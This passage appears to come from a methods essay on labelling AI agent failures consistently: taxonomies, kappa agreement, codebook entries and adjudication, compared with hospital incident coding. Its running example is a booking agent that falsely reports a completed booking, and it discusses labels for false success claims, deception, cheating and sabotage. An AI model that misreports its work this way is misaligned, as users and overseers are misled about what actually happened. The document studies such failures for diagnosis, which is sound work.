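No one has separated these influences by having the same people label the same defects with and without knowledge of the code. The practical inference for a team labelling agent failures is to give each question to someone who can answer it. An outside reviewer can see in the trace that the booking agent repeated a call. Someone who knows the booking tool should say whether the call was valid, and someone who deals with customers can best judge the harm.

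### Four questions about one agent failure

Li and colleagues use a design like ODC's for agents. Their reviewers answer four questions about each failure episode.

| Axis | Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Source | What was mainly responsible? | The agent, something outside it, or a mixture |
| Stage | Where in the work did the fault enter? | Model and training, understanding the goal, planning, execution, final response |
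| Capability | Which ability failed? | Perception, learning and memory, reasoning, carrying out actions, self-regulation, interaction |
| Type | What exactly happened? | 65 types in 16 families |

In one of their examples, which closely resembles the booking agent, an agent keeps retrying a failed tool call without using the error it gets back. Li and colleagues code the retrying as the agent's own failure in self-regulation during execution. If the request was valid and the outside service was down, they code the failed call as an external fault in carrying out actions, also during execution. If the agent had made up an argument for the call, the source would change to the agent and the type to "tool misuse".

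Reviewers therefore don't have to decide whether the outage or the retrying matters more. Labelling episodes records the two events separately, and the axes show how they are alike and how they differ. A manager can use the labels to count external faults, and an engineer working on error recovery can use the same labels to count failures of self-regulation.

The booking agent's false report is harder to classify. It clearly belongs to the final response, but a reviewer could attribute it to self-regulation, because the agent didn't check its work, or to interaction, because it misled the user. The boundary rules in the paper don't settle which. With separate axes, reviewers don't have to choose which question to answer, but they can still disagree about the answer to one of them.

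Li and colleagues produced the 65 types by merging labels for the same mechanism and splitting failures that differed in cause, in the evidence that identifies them or in the remedy. They kept a category only if it added something useful for diagnosis or engineering. When they tested the list on GitHub records, they added a type only after several records showed a mechanism that no existing type covered. Under these rules, a booking team would probably merge "wrong date format" with "wrong airport code format", since a check on arguments would catch both, and keep "service unavailable" separate.

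The four axes overlap more than the word "orthogonal" suggests. Of the 783 GitHub episodes in which the agent's ability to carry out actions was at issue, 771 occurred during execution, so a reviewer who chooses that capability can almost always predict the stage. Each type also belongs to only one source, so two reviewers who blame different sources will usually choose different types as well. If one blames the agent for "tool misuse" and the other blames an "external API or tool failure", their one disagreement counts twice. A team adapting the scheme could ask reviewers only for the type and derive the source from it.

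Separating the questions didn't produce agreement by itself. Reviewers already coded stage and capability in the pilot, when kappa was only about 0.3 to 0.4. Before kappa rose, Li and colleagues rewrote the codebook and the templates for extracting evidence, and gave the second reviewer practice, so it isn't clear how much each change contributed.

### Whether fewer categories give higher agreement

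Comparisons between separate studies can support either answer. In Jones's post, two people sorted 215 changes to Linux into four kinds of maintenance with a kappa of 0.81, far higher than the kappa for the five raters who chose among 13 impacts. But El Emam and Wieczorek's second pair of raters did just as well with 11 defect types. Li and colleagues provide a fairer test, because the same two people labelled the same episodes on axes with very different numbers of labels. The last column shows estimates of raw agreement on the GitHub episodes, calculated from the published kappas and the overall distribution of labels.

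| Axis | Categories | Kappa, 150 GitHub episodes | Kappa, 80 records from papers | Estimated raw agreement, GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 3 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 85% |
| Stage | 5 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 88% |
| Capability | 6 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 82% |
| Type | 65 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 69% |

Measured by kappa alone, reviewers agreed almost as well with 65 categories as with 3 on the GitHub episodes, and the difference was smaller than the sampling error. On the records from papers, kappa was higher with the 65 categories than with five stages or six capabilities.

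The reviewers probably chose different types for about 31% of the GitHub episodes but different sources for only 15%. Kappa hides much of this difference because chance agreement falls as the number of categories rises. To reach a kappa of 0.70, reviewers need to agree on 85% of cases with two equally common categories but only 73% with ten. At the same kappa, more of the labels an engineer receives will therefore depend on who assigned them when there are ten categories.

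Reviewers also agree less often on a combination of short axes than on each axis alone. Source, stage and capability together have 14 answers, which form 90 possible combinations, so reviewers can draw many distinctions after learning a few categories. But if disagreements on the three axes were unrelated, reviewers would match on all three for only about 61% of the GitHub episodes. Separate axes do let the team see which question caused the mismatch.

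In *Using the ISO/IEC 9126 product quality model to classify defects*, Vetro', Zazworka and colleagues (2012) tested more directly how the number of categories affects agreement. Three students and three senior engineers classified 78 defects from a web application by the software qualities they harmed. The scheme has six broad qualities, such as functionality and usability, divided into 22 narrower ones. Participants could choose several qualities for one defect, so the researchers used weighted agreement measures that give credit for partial matches. The table averages the results for the pairs in each group.

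| Group | Raw agreement, 6 categories | Raw agreement, 22 categories | Kappa, 6 categories | Kappa, 22 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 61% | 34% | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| Senior engineers | 62% | 45% | 0.38 | 0.38 |

With 22 categories, raw agreement fell for both groups, but kappa fell only for the students. The engineers' agreement fell no more than expected from the lower chance agreement. Experience may therefore matter more when distinctions are fine. The evidence is thin, since each pair had only about 13 defects in common per session and the three engineers were co-authors of the paper. All six participants complained that the defect reports had too little information, which may have kept agreement low at both levels.

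*Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that watches an agent at work, diagnoses failures and offers advice drawn from earlier recoveries. It uses three broad categories: invalid actions, lack of progress, and reasoning that the agent's observations don't support. Two annotators reached kappas of 0.82 to 0.89, well above those for Li and colleagues' 65 types. At first sight, this is strong evidence for using very short lists.

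However, those kappas measure agreement on three yes-or-no questions rather than on the three categories. The annotators judged whether the agent needed help (0.89), whether it recovered (0.82) and whether the advice was useful (0.82). Ji and colleagues don't report how well people agreed on which kind of failure had occurred. The annotators also belonged to the research team and judged short stretches of a trace, whereas Li and colleagues' reviewers worked from GitHub discussions and papers. At most, the comparison suggests that people can agree well on narrow questions about a few steps, but their agreement on the three broad categories remains untested.

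### What merging categories costs

Merging categories never lowers raw agreement, but it can lower kappa. Suppose two reviewers sort 90 traces, and each puts 30 in "tool failure", 30 in "repetition" and 30 in "false report". They agree on all 30 false reports, 20 tool failures and 20 repetitions. On the other 20 traces, one reviewer chooses "tool failure" and the other "repetition". Raw agreement is 78% and kappa is 0.67.

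If the team merges "tool failure" with "repetition", the reviewers agree on everything and kappa rises to 1. If it merges "repetition" with "false report", raw agreement stays at 78%, because nobody confused those two. Chance agreement rises from 33% to 56%, however, and kappa falls to 0.50. In general, merging two categories raises kappa only if

a > (1 − kappa) × b

where kappa is the value before the merger, a is the share of cases that reviewers split between the two categories, and b is the share they would split by chance. A rise after merging therefore shows that reviewers confuse that pair unusually often, as El Emam and Wieczorek's first pair did with "assignment" and "data". El Emam and Wieczorek suggest either merging the two types or defining "data" more clearly.

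Even with a kappa of 1, a merged category may be too broad to guide a repair. Chillarege and colleagues give a better test than agreement: two types should be merged if they point to the same stage of development and nobody needs the extra detail. For agents, the equivalent is to merge two categories that lead to the same investigation and repair.

Ji and colleagues measured what a system can lose by ignoring finer distinctions. Sentry divides lack of progress and unsupported reasoning into seven narrower labels, such as looping, stopping at the wrong time and drifting from the objective, and uses them to choose which past lessons to show a failing agent. They varied how Sentry chose lessons on two sets of web tasks, WebShop and Mind2Web Replay, where a perfect score is 1.

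| How Sentry chose lessons | WebShop | Mind2Web Replay |
|---|---|---|
| Without using categories | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| By broad category | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| By broad category and narrower label | 0.50 | 0.73 |

More than half of the improvement came from the narrower labels, which separate failures that need different advice. An agent stuck in a loop may need to change its search terms, whereas one that has found the right product and stopped needs to buy it, though both count as a lack of progress. The size of the benefit also depends on other settings. With the narrower labels and up to ten lessons instead of five, the scores fell to 0.46 and 0.69.

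A language model assigned Sentry's labels to both new failures and stored lessons, so the system could benefit from labels that the model applied consistently, even if people would have chosen different ones. If a team's engineers read the labels, the engineers and reviewers must also understand them in the same way.

Li and colleagues provide a smaller piece of evidence about what a single "tool failure" category would hide. They inspected 50 episodes in which an agent failed while carrying out an action and found a visible fix for 17. Ten of the 17 were external faults, and developers fixed all of them outside the agent. The other seven were agent faults, of which developers fixed four in the agent itself and three through configuration, the framework or documentation. This is consistent with the idea that source labels direct people to where the fix belongs, but the test is partly circular.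 The GitHub records described fixes, so a reviewer could have seen where the repair was made before deciding what was responsible.

A team that uses narrow labels can combine them into broader totals in a few seconds, but splitting a broad label means reading the traces again. Narrow labels do take reviewers longer, and reviewers may not make the finer distinctions reliably. A sensible compromise is to measure agreement at both levels on a pilot sample. If reviewers agree that the booking agent misused a tool but disagree about how, the team can use the broad label to follow trends and leave the narrow one to the engineer who fixes the problem.

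## Boundary rules, training and adjudication

A new reviewer will know only what the codebook contains. Given only MAST's definition of step repetition, they would have to guess whether five retries of a failed booking count as repetition. A team can remove most of that guesswork by writing fuller entries, testing them on real disagreements and deciding in advance how to settle any that remain.

### A full entry for "repetition without progress"

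A usable entry states what the reviewer must find in the trace and what doesn't count. It also needs a rule against the category's nearest rival, a clear case and a near miss. The booking team might write this one, with the failure episode as the unit of analysis:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Definition | The agent repeats a failed action without changing anything that could alter the result. |
| Required evidence | At least three calls to the same tool with the same arguments, each of which returned an error or an empty result. The calls need not be consecutive. Quote the step numbers. |
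| Extent | The episode runs from the first unchanged retry to the last. |
| Exclusions | Retries that the tool's response asked for, such as "try again in 30 seconds". Checks on a job that is still running. Repeats of a call that had already succeeded, which belong under "redundant step". |
| Rule against "tool failure" | Label the first failed call separately, by its cause. Label the unchanged retries as repetition even if the tool was down throughout. If the agent retried once and stopped, there is no repetition episode. |
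| Clear case | The booking agent sends the same request in steps 2 to 7 and gets the same error each time. The episode is steps 3 to 7. |
| Near miss | The agent sends the request twice, then rewrites the date in another format and gets the same error. Only two of the three calls were identical. |

Reviewers can apply this entry by comparing calls and responses. Dong and colleagues' rule for loops instead depends on whether the agent could have developed an alternative, which a trace may not show. The choice to allow one retry is arbitrary, and a team with unreliable tools might allow two. Because the entry matches calls literally, it misses an agent that rewords the same hopeless search ten times. A team could extend the entry to equivalent calls, but reviewers would then have to judge which calls are equivalent.

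*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has detailed entries for 18 categories of agent failure. To label a failure an "algorithmic bug", a reviewer must quote the faulty line or a test result that pinpoints the error, and a score of zero isn't enough.

Their entries distinguish three similar categories by how the agent checked its work before declaring success. If it passed the tests that came with the task but failed the hidden ones, the label is "hidden-test regression". If it relied on a check it had improvised, the label is "false success claim". If it ran no substantive check although one was available, the label is "unverified claim".

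The taxonomy has no rule for choosing between "plan over implementation" and "premature termination", though both describe an agent that announces its next action and then stops without taking it. One group of reviewers used "premature termination" for three traces, and the other never used it.

### The calibration cycle

A team can use calibration to find out which rules it still needs. Suppose two reviewers on the booking team independently label the same 100 failure episodes. The team has already marked where each episode starts and ends, so the reviewers can disagree only about the category. In the table, the rows show the first reviewer's labels and the columns show the second's.

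| | Tool failure | Wrong argument | Repetition | False report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool failure | 18 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 30 |
| Wrong argument | 2 | 17 | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| Repetition | 7 | 1 | 20 | 2 | 30 |
| False report | 0 | 0 | 1 | 19 | 20 |
| Total | 27 | 21 | 31 | 21 | 100 |

The two reviewers agree on 74 of 100 episodes, for a kappa of 0.65. Of the 26 disagreements, 16 are between "tool failure" and "repetition", so the team should start there. One reviewer chose "tool failure" in 9 of those 16 and the other chose it in 7, so neither consistently prefers one label. This nearly even split suggests that the codebook doesn't settle these cases. A split of 15 to 1 would suggest that one reviewer had misread an entry, which a short conversation might fix.

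The reviewers reread the 16 episodes and find that in most of them the service was down and the agent kept retrying. They write the "tool failure" boundary rule shown in the entry above and label 100 fresh episodes. This time they disagree over the two categories on only 4 episodes and agree on 86 overall, for a kappa of about 0.81. McHugh's formula gives 95% intervals for kappa of roughly 0.53 to 0.77 in the first round and 0.72 to 0.90 in the second. The improvement is probably real, but the team can't be sure how large it is.

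The team should check the whole table again after adding a rule, because a stricter entry can push cases into neighbouring categories. Shi and colleagues saw this when they revised entries for a language model labelling traces. Tightening "false success claim" could move cases into "unverified claim". They got better results when they changed one entry at a time.

### SymFail: three reviewers and a final ruling

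Trained reviewers can still disagree a good deal. For their SymFail dataset, Luan and colleagues had reviewers with software engineering backgrounds label 536 failed traces from three multi-agent systems working on web tasks. The reviewers first practised on examples with known labels. Three of them then independently reviewed every trace, marking which of four categories applied, choosing a primary category, identifying the failing step and citing evidence for their choices.

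The four categories, adapted from MAST, are a broken task constraint, repetition or stalled progress, an unresolved runtime condition (such as an error or timeout), and a mismatch between the agent's plan, action and outcome.

| Question | Kappa | Average agreement between two reviewers | All three agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary category | 0.62 | 90% | 86% |
| Exact set of categories | 0.57 | 65% | 52% |
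| Broken constraint present? | 0.70 | 94% | 91% |
| Repeated or stalled progress present? | 0.37 | 79% | 69% |
| Unresolved runtime condition present? | 0.72 | 86% | 79% |
| Plan, action and outcome mismatch present? | 0.69 | 88% | 83% |

At least two reviewers chose the same failing step in 95.9% of traces, including the 73.9% in which all three did.

Agreement was clearly weakest for repeated or stalled progress, with a kappa of 0.374 and a 95% interval of 0.31 to 0.44. Luan and colleagues responded with a rule that the category applies only if the agent repeats itself, or does something equivalent, after the trace has shown that its current plan can't succeed. A first failure, one justified retry or a retry based on new evidence doesn't count. An unresolved problem without repetition goes under "unresolved runtime condition".

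The exclusions are clear, but reviewers could still disagree about when a trace shows that a plan can't succeed. Luan and colleagues leave broader independent relabelling to future work, so their study doesn't show whether the rule raises agreement.

A fourth reviewer then read each trace along with the three sets of labels, made the final decision, and could overrule all three reviewers. In 113 traces (21%), the final set of categories differed from the combined labels of the first three. The fourth reviewer added 123 labels that nobody had proposed and removed 69, including 16 broken-constraint labels that all three reviewers had given.

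Of the 123 added labels, 86 were for repeated or stalled progress, making up 30% of that category's final labels. The published agreement figures imply that the first three reviewers applied the category to about 21% of traces on average, but it applies to 54% in the final dataset. A rule that narrows the category can't explain that rise, so the fourth reviewer probably understood the category more broadly than the others.

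The kappa of 0.62 for the primary category is hard to reconcile with the paper's other figures. When two reviewers agree 90% of the time, kappa can be that low only if about 85% of their primary labels went to one category. Yet no category has more than 38% of the final primary labels. To reduce that category's share from 85% to 38% or less, the fourth reviewer would have had to overrule a unanimous choice in about 200 traces, but the final annotation differed from all three reviewers' annotations in only 100. At least one of these figures must be wrong. The kappas for the four separate categories don't have this problem, so they are safer to rely on.

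### Separate yes-or-no questions in Harbor-Index

Shi and colleagues labelled failures while building Harbor-Index, a collection of difficult agent tasks drawn from 29 benchmarks. Two panels of three people, with no members in common, reviewed the same 182 failed traces. For each trace, they answered a yes-or-no question about each of 18 categories and cited evidence. These details come from the paper's appendix, but its main text describes two annotators, 200 traces and 12 categories.

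Pooled over all 18 questions, kappa between the panels was 0.66, and it was at least 0.5 for 12 of the 18 categories. Most of the 3,276 answers from each panel were "no". The published counts imply that at least one panel said yes in about 275 cases, and that both said yes in only about 140 of those. The table's last two columns are also calculated from the published counts and kappas.

| Category | Panel 1 yes | Panel 2 yes | Kappa | Both yes | Either yes |
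|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change made in the wrong place | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 2 | 2 |
| Unverified claim | 27 | 21 | 0.81 | 20 | 28 |
| Blocked by the environment | 7 | 8 | 0.65 | 5 | 10 |
| Calculation mismatch | 22 | 7 | 0.45 | 7 | 22 |
| Checker enforces an unstated requirement | 16 | 34 | 0.32 | 10 | 40 |
| Premature termination | 0 | 3 | 0.00 | 0 | 3 |

The perfect kappa in the first row is based on two traces and the zero in the last row on three, so the calculation row is more informative. The first panel marked 22 traces in that row, including all seven that the second panel marked. The panels therefore agreed on those seven but differed on how broadly to apply the category. Shi and colleagues say the first panel used the category as a catch-all for questions with numerical answers, which might be fixed by adding an exclusion to its definition.

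The category for unstated requirements is probably harder to fix. Reviewers must decide whether the agent's reading of the task was defensible, and careful reviewers can disagree about that even with the same evidence.

Breaking a judgement into yes-or-no questions doesn't guarantee agreement. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of language models that solved puzzles together, each given only part of the information. Four experts labelled 100 of the conversations using a shared guideline with definitions, common boundary cases and worked examples.

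| Question | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|
| Did the agents combine facts from both sides before committing to an answer? | 0.69 |
| Did either agent ask its partner a specific factual question? | 0.65 |
| Did the receiving agent recompute the answer before the conversation ended? | 0.57 |
| Could every claim be traced to information that an agent had been given? | 0.40 |

The last question is about visible evidence, yet it produced the least agreement. Sun and colleagues explain that it is hard to find every invented value in a long chain of deductions. A reviewer can spot a question by skimming, but has to check every number to rule out an invented one, and missing one can change the answer. If a team asked reviewers to list the untraceable claims they found, it could tell whether they disagreed about a claim or had missed it.

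### Choosing a final label

A majority vote takes little effort and removes one person's slips, but it also discards anything that only one person noticed. In SymFail, three reviewers split two to one on the complete annotation (the categories, the primary category and the failing step) in 214 traces. The fourth reviewer agreed with the majority in 124, with the dissenter in 48 and with neither side in 42. These rulings may be wrong too, but they show that a vote and a careful rereading often give different results. In another 112 traces, all three annotations differed, so there was no majority. A team with an even number of reviewers also needs a rule for ties.

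Taking the union means keeping a label if anyone gave it. Shi and colleagues did this for their final labels, reasoning that one person who can quote concrete evidence is enough. This suits a search for rare, serious failures, where missing a case is worse than checking a false alarm. But the union is a poor way to estimate how common a failure is. In their study, the number of traces with a checker that enforced an unstated requirement was 10 if both panels had to say yes and 40 if only one did. False alarms also accumulate as reviewers are added. If each reviewer wrongly flags 5% of traces, independently of the others, a union of two reviewers wrongly flags about 10% and a union of six about 26%.

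An expert who rereads the trace can correct a mistake that every reviewer made, as the fourth SymFail reviewer may have done with the 16 unanimous labels. But the final labels then depend on one person's reading of the codebook. Luan and colleagues rightly calculated kappa from the three independent sets of labels, before the rulings, so it doesn't measure the reliability of the final labels. A team could measure that reliability by having a second expert rule on a sample of the same traces without seeing the first expert's decisions.

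A team can also record reviewers' disagreement instead of resolving it, as In and colleagues did with their ranked steps. If a manager needs a count, the team can report a range, such as 5 to 10 traces in which the environment blocked the agent.

A good default for most teams is to store every original label, use an expert's ruling for the failures that engineers will work on, and report how often the expert overruled the reviewers. The expert should also turn each ruling into a written rule where possible, or reviewers will have the same disagreement over the next batch of traces. Luan and colleagues released the initial labels and evidence along with the final ones, so other researchers can settle the disagreements differently.

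### Testing the codebook on people who didn't write it

High agreement after discussion, such as MAST's, is weak evidence of how well a new reviewer would do with the codebook alone, because the group may not have written down everything it agreed on.

A team can find out with a separate test:

1. Recruit at least three people who took no part in writing the codebook but know the agent's tools about as well as its authors do.
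2. Give them the codebook and a practice set with written answers. They shouldn't discuss either with the authors or with one another, and the team should record any questions they ask.
3. Have the newcomers and the authors independently label the same fresh traces, including enough examples of each important category.
4. For each category, calculate agreement among the newcomers, among the authors and between the two groups.

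Comparing agreement among the taxonomy's authors with agreement among newcomers helps show what needs fixing. If the authors reach a kappa of 0.85 on "repetition" and the newcomers only 0.55, the authors are probably relying on something they haven't written down. If the newcomers agree with one another but not with the authors, the entry is clear but conveys the wrong meaning. If both groups have low agreement, the distinction may be too fine or the traces may lack the necessary evidence.

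The newcomers' questions show where rules are missing. But once the team has discussed the answers with them, they are no longer newcomers, so different people should test the revised codebook. Recruiting a few newcomers for each round is therefore better than using everyone in the first.

Shi and colleagues compared two separate panels, which is closer to this test than measuring kappa within one group that settles its differences between rounds. The panels' agreement of 0.66 is close to the 0.65 for Li and colleagues' failure types. These two results suggest that a team whose own reviewers score 0.85 or 0.90 should expect lower agreement from newcomers.

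### Labels that impute a motive

A reviewer can label the booking agent's last message a "false report" by checking it against the airline's database. To label it "deception", the reviewer must also believe that the agent had noticed the failure and meant to mislead the user. The trace is equally consistent with an agent that misread the error, or one that produced the usual closing line for a booking task. "Cheating" has the same problem, because a trace can show that an agent opened a file containing the answers, but often not whether it was looking for them.

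The four categories in SymFail, the 18 in Harbor-Index and the four questions in *The Collaboration Tax* don't require reviewers to judge motive, so their kappas can't show how well people would agree on "deception" or "cheating". The closest evidence is indirect. In Harbor-Index, the three categories for agents that wrongly believed their work was finished had kappas of 0.74 to 0.81, and none required reviewers to judge intent. Reviewers for *CUA-SWE* agreed less on how an agent had interpreted what it saw than on whether it had seen it, and judging motive requires a further inference. Low agreement on motive seems likely, though a direct comparison on the same traces would be much better evidence.

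Do and colleagues based their reviewer instructions almost entirely on visible acts. Reviewers were to judge only the behaviour in the log and assume nothing about actions they couldn't see. For wasted resources, the instructions list signs such as rerunning a test that has already passed. Reviewers were to mark ambiguous cases as "no". That default will miss some real violations, but it gives every reviewer the same rule when the evidence is unclear.

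The researchers still judged intent in one case. Running code can alter files by accident, so they manually checked whether the agent "genuinely intended" to create or change certain files. They could have checked instead whether the agent had issued a command to write to those files.

A team can usually replace a motive label with one or more acts:

| Motive label | Observable replacement | Evidence to quote |
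|---|---|---|
| Deception | Reported a result that the tool responses or final state contradict | The claim and the contradicting record |
| Cheating | Opened or used material that the task prohibited | The prohibition and the command |
| Sabotage | Changed or deleted files outside the task | The scope of the task and the change |
| Laziness | Stopped with a stated requirement unattempted | The requirement and the final steps |

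Some traces include the model's written reasoning. If the booking agent wrote that it would hide the error so that the task looked complete, a reviewer could quote that sentence and apply a category such as "stated plan to mislead", which still describes something visible in the trace. The lack of such a sentence wouldn't show that the false report was an honest mistake.

Why an agent made a false report can affect the fix, since a clearer error message may help an agent that misread the response but not one that ignored it. After labelling, the team can investigate the cause by rerunning the booking task with an unmistakable error message. If the false reports disappear, misreading becomes the more likely explanation. If they continue at the same rate, the team has a reason to look for another cause. The label "false report" is correct in both cases.

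## Patient-safety coding and the overuse of "other"

Reviewers testing a codebook have time to read an entry before choosing a category, but in a hospital the first person to label a failure is often a nurse or doctor with patients waiting. Hospitals have gathered millions of labels this way, and a large share are "other" or "miscellaneous".

### How hospitals code an incident

A person filing a hospital incident report picks an event type, a level of harm and a location from fixed lists, then describes what happened in free text. *A Machine Learning Approach with Human-AI Collaboration for Automated Classification* (Chen, 2024) points out that the event type helps direct the report to the right analyst, so a wrong choice can delay the response as well as distort the statistics.

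Trained coders sometimes reread the incident narrative and assign new codes from a codebook, usually for research. The incident then has two labels, one from a reporter who was there and had a few minutes to choose it, and one from a coder who worked from the narrative with the definitions at hand.

Many codebooks draw on the World Health Organization's International Classification for Patient Safety (ICPS), which separates an incident's type from its contributing factors and its outcome for the patient. *A Comprehensive Overview of Medical Error in Hospitals* (de Feijter, de Grave and colleagues, 2012) used the 13 ICPS incident types to code about 1,000 incidents from a Dutch hospital. The types include medication, documentation, infrastructure and patient accidents. In the paper's examples, a nurse slipping on a wet floor belongs under infrastructure and a patient falling in the bathroom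 under patient accidents. A patient who slips on a wet bathroom floor seems to fit both. The researchers gave some reports two or three types.

The PatIent SAfety (PISA) system, from Cardiff University, also has separate axes. McFadzean, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Patient safety in prisons*, used it to code 3,652 reports from English prisons. In one, a prisoner ran out of anti-epileptic drugs. No renewal was in place and the pharmacy had no stock that day. The drugs arrived two days later, and the prisoner had three seizures. A coder could divide the report like this:

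| Axis | What the coder might record |
|---|---|
| Incident type | Medication not supplied when due |
| Contributory incident | Prescription not renewed |
| Contributing factor | No stock at the pharmacy |
| Harm outcome | Missed doses and three seizures |
| Harm severity | One level on a fixed scale |

The booking agent's failure divides in much the same way. The incidents are the repeated call and the false report, a possible contributing factor is a vague error message, and the harm is that the user has no seat. Coding harm on a separate axis lets a team find its most damaging failures, whatever their type.

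The axes still overlap in places. Coders recorded self-harm as the incident type in 1,019 of the prison reports and as the outcome in 1,095.

PISA coders recorded only what the prison reports stated. If a nurse reported giving a wrong dose but didn't mention that the ward was short-staffed, coders could not record staffing as a contributing factor. This rule removes one source of disagreement, but the codes then describe the report more than the incident. Coders could not identify any contributing factor in 18% of the prison reports.

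### Agreement among trained coders

*Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* (Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues, 2025) applied the ICPS to 300 investigations of serious incidents in Australia. Two researchers coded 20 together, then another 40 independently. They agreed almost perfectly on the incident type and less well one level down, where coders choose, for example, between a diagnosis problem and a treatment problem.

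*Getting the whole story* (Van Dael, Gillespie and colleagues, 2021) compared patients' complaints with staff reports of the same events at a London hospital. Two coders placed each event in one of three domains (clinical, management or relationship), then chose a narrower problem category.

| Study | What the coders read | Broad categories | Narrower categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowditch and colleagues | 40 finished investigations | kappa 0.95 | kappa 0.82 |
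| McFadzean and colleagues | A fifth of the prison reports | kappa 0.82 | not reported |
| de Feijter and colleagues | Incident reports, complaints and reviews of patients' charts | kappa 0.73 | not reported |
| Van Dael and colleagues | 60 staff reports | AC1 0.78 | not reported |
| Van Dael and colleagues | 108 events from complaints | AC1 0.69 | AC1 0.55 |

In both studies that measured agreement at two levels of detail, coders agreed less at the more detailed level. Kappa is never higher than raw agreement, so the Australian coders disagreed on at most two of the 40 incident types and at most seven of the narrower codes. For the London complaints, Gwet's formula limits chance agreement to one third with three domains and one seventh with seven problem categories. Raw agreement was therefore between 69% and 79% on the domains and between 55% and 61% on the categories, which means the two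 coders chose different categories for about four events in ten.

The material being coded may affect agreement as much as the number of categories does. Both the Australian and the Dutch coders used the ICPS, yet the Dutch kappa was much lower, even though the Dutch researchers discussed the coding of 300 reports beforehand and the Australians only 20. The Australians coded investigation reports, averaging 21.5 pages, in which someone had already worked out what happened. Length alone doesn't explain the difference, because Van Dael and colleagues found better agreement on short staff reports than on patients' more complex accounts. Reviewers of agent failures would probably agree more when labelling an engineer's written diagnosis than when labelling the raw trace, so a high kappa on diagnoses is poor evidence that they can label traces consistently.

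None of the figures in the table cover contributing factors, which usually matter more to the repair than the incident type does. In the Australian study, five researchers classified 923 factors, with one person coding each report. They met weekly to settle unclear cases, such as how to tell an organisation's policies from a ward's local practices, and recorded their decisions in a version-controlled codebook. This is good practice, but it doesn't show whether two of them would have classified the same factor the same way.

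### Where reporters' own labels go wrong

Staff who report incidents often choose a harm label that contradicts their own description. Researchers studied a sample of 388 reports about injectable end-of-life medication from the national database for England and Wales, which England has since replaced. Staff had filed all of them as "no harm", but 107 (28%) described harm to the patient or family, including one hastened death.

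Some of this gap arises because the researchers counted psychological harm, which the national definitions did not explicitly include at the time. But only 11 of the 107 reports described psychological harm alone. The other 96 described physical harm, such as overdoses and delays in relieving pain. Two of the researchers agreed on severity with a kappa of 0.79, so people can apply a harm scale fairly consistently when they have the same definitions and time to use them. The 28% figure comes from one kind of care and may be higher or lower elsewhere.

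A badly worded question can produce the same error thousands of times. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) publishes figures from a national collection of voluntary hospital reports. Reporters chose "no harm" for 19,664 of 81,427 pressure ulcers (24%), even though a pressure ulcer is by definition an injury. AHRQ's *Network of Patient Safety Databases Chartbook, 2023* (2023) attributes this to a misreading of the question, which asks about the "residual harm" left after any treatment. Reporters apparently chose "no harm" when the patient had recovered. This arguably answers the question as written, so rewording it would probably help more than training reporters.

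The label also depends on who assigns it and when. Patients in the London study described 78 events as causing major harm or death, but staff had recorded 69% of those as low harm, no harm or a near miss. Staff usually report soon after an event, while patients complain later, when they know more about the consequences, though they may misjudge what caused them. The booking agent's user may discover the missing reservation only at the airport, so a reviewer who labels the trace before then should be able to revise the harm level later.

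### How many reports end up in "other"

Chen cites an estimate that a quarter of patient-safety reports have a vague label such as "miscellaneous" or "other", and that somebody must then spend time reclassifying them. The share in AHRQ's database is far larger. These are its figures for reports in one version of the federal format through 2022:

| Event type | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Other | 1,217,623 | 53.8% |
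| Medication or other substance | 466,911 | 20.6% |
| Fall | 243,449 | 10.8% |
| Surgery or anaesthesia | 128,442 | 5.7% |
| Pressure ulcer | 81,427 | 3.6% |
| Device or supply | 65,699 | 2.9% |
| Perinatal | 30,346 | 1.3% |
| Blood or blood product | 26,129 | 1.2% |
| Multiple types | 2,642 | 0.1% |

According to AHRQ, the yearly share of "Other" ranged from 43.0% to 59.4% between 2013 and 2022, although the counts printed beside the lower figure work out to 47%. Contributing factors were even less informative, with 81% of the 691,719 reports that gave one listing "Other". Hospitals report voluntarily, so none of these figures measures how often incidents occur.

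American Data Network, a commercial reporting organisation, gives a similar share, 43.56% over four years, in *What is Patient Safety Event Reporting?* The figure is worth following up, but it can't be treated as independent confirmation because the company's reports may also be in the federal database.

Trained coders use residual categories much less. In the prison study, only 71 of 3,652 reports (1.9%) went into the category for incidents that fitted nowhere else. This comparison overstates the difference, because the coders had already excluded 460 reports that a frontline form has to accept. Those reports either didn't describe a patient-safety incident or had too little information to show what happened.

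### Why people choose "other"

Reporters probably did not choose many of the "Other" labels in the federal data. Hospitals record incidents in their own systems, and the data must then be converted to the federal format. AHRQ believes that this conversion accounts for most of the "Other" labels. A hospital may have recorded a fall or a medication error correctly, but the report can still become "Other" if the hospital's system has no fields that match the federal ones. An agent team that maps its local categories to a general taxonomy runs the same risk unless it also keeps the local labels.

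A form's rules can also force reporters to choose "Other". The federal format allows a report to be classed as a fall only if somebody has fallen. A wet floor on which nobody has slipped is an "unsafe condition", which the format allows under only three of the named types in the table (medication, devices and blood). As a result, 82% of unsafe conditions are in "Other". This restriction explains little of the total number of reports in "Other", however, because half of the incidents that reached a patient are also there.

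Reporters get little practice with most categories on a long menu. The maternity units in Chen's study had 25 event types. Over two years, the seven most common types received 627 reports and the remaining 18 shared 234, an average of 13 each. Few staff would have used any one of those less common types more than once or twice.

Chen also notes that reporters can't always easily find the descriptions of event types, and that their choice varies with their profession and understanding of the incident. Gong writes in *Challenges and Opportunities of Patient Safety Event Reporting* (2022) that hospitals often add categories unsystematically, creating overlaps that confuse reporters further. Hospitals that add categories one at a time to reduce the use of "other" can therefore increase it.

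Gong also blames clinical workload, which leaves staff little time for reports. "Other" is the quickest answer on the federal form, because each named type brings up further questions. It also makes a report more likely to count as complete, since AHRQ requires only an answer to every question that applies, and few apply to "Other". In an older version of the format, 47.6% of reports were complete, compared with 29.4% in the newer one, and AHRQ attributes most of the difference to the use of "Other". A manager who judged reporters by how completely they filled in the form would reward the least informative answer.

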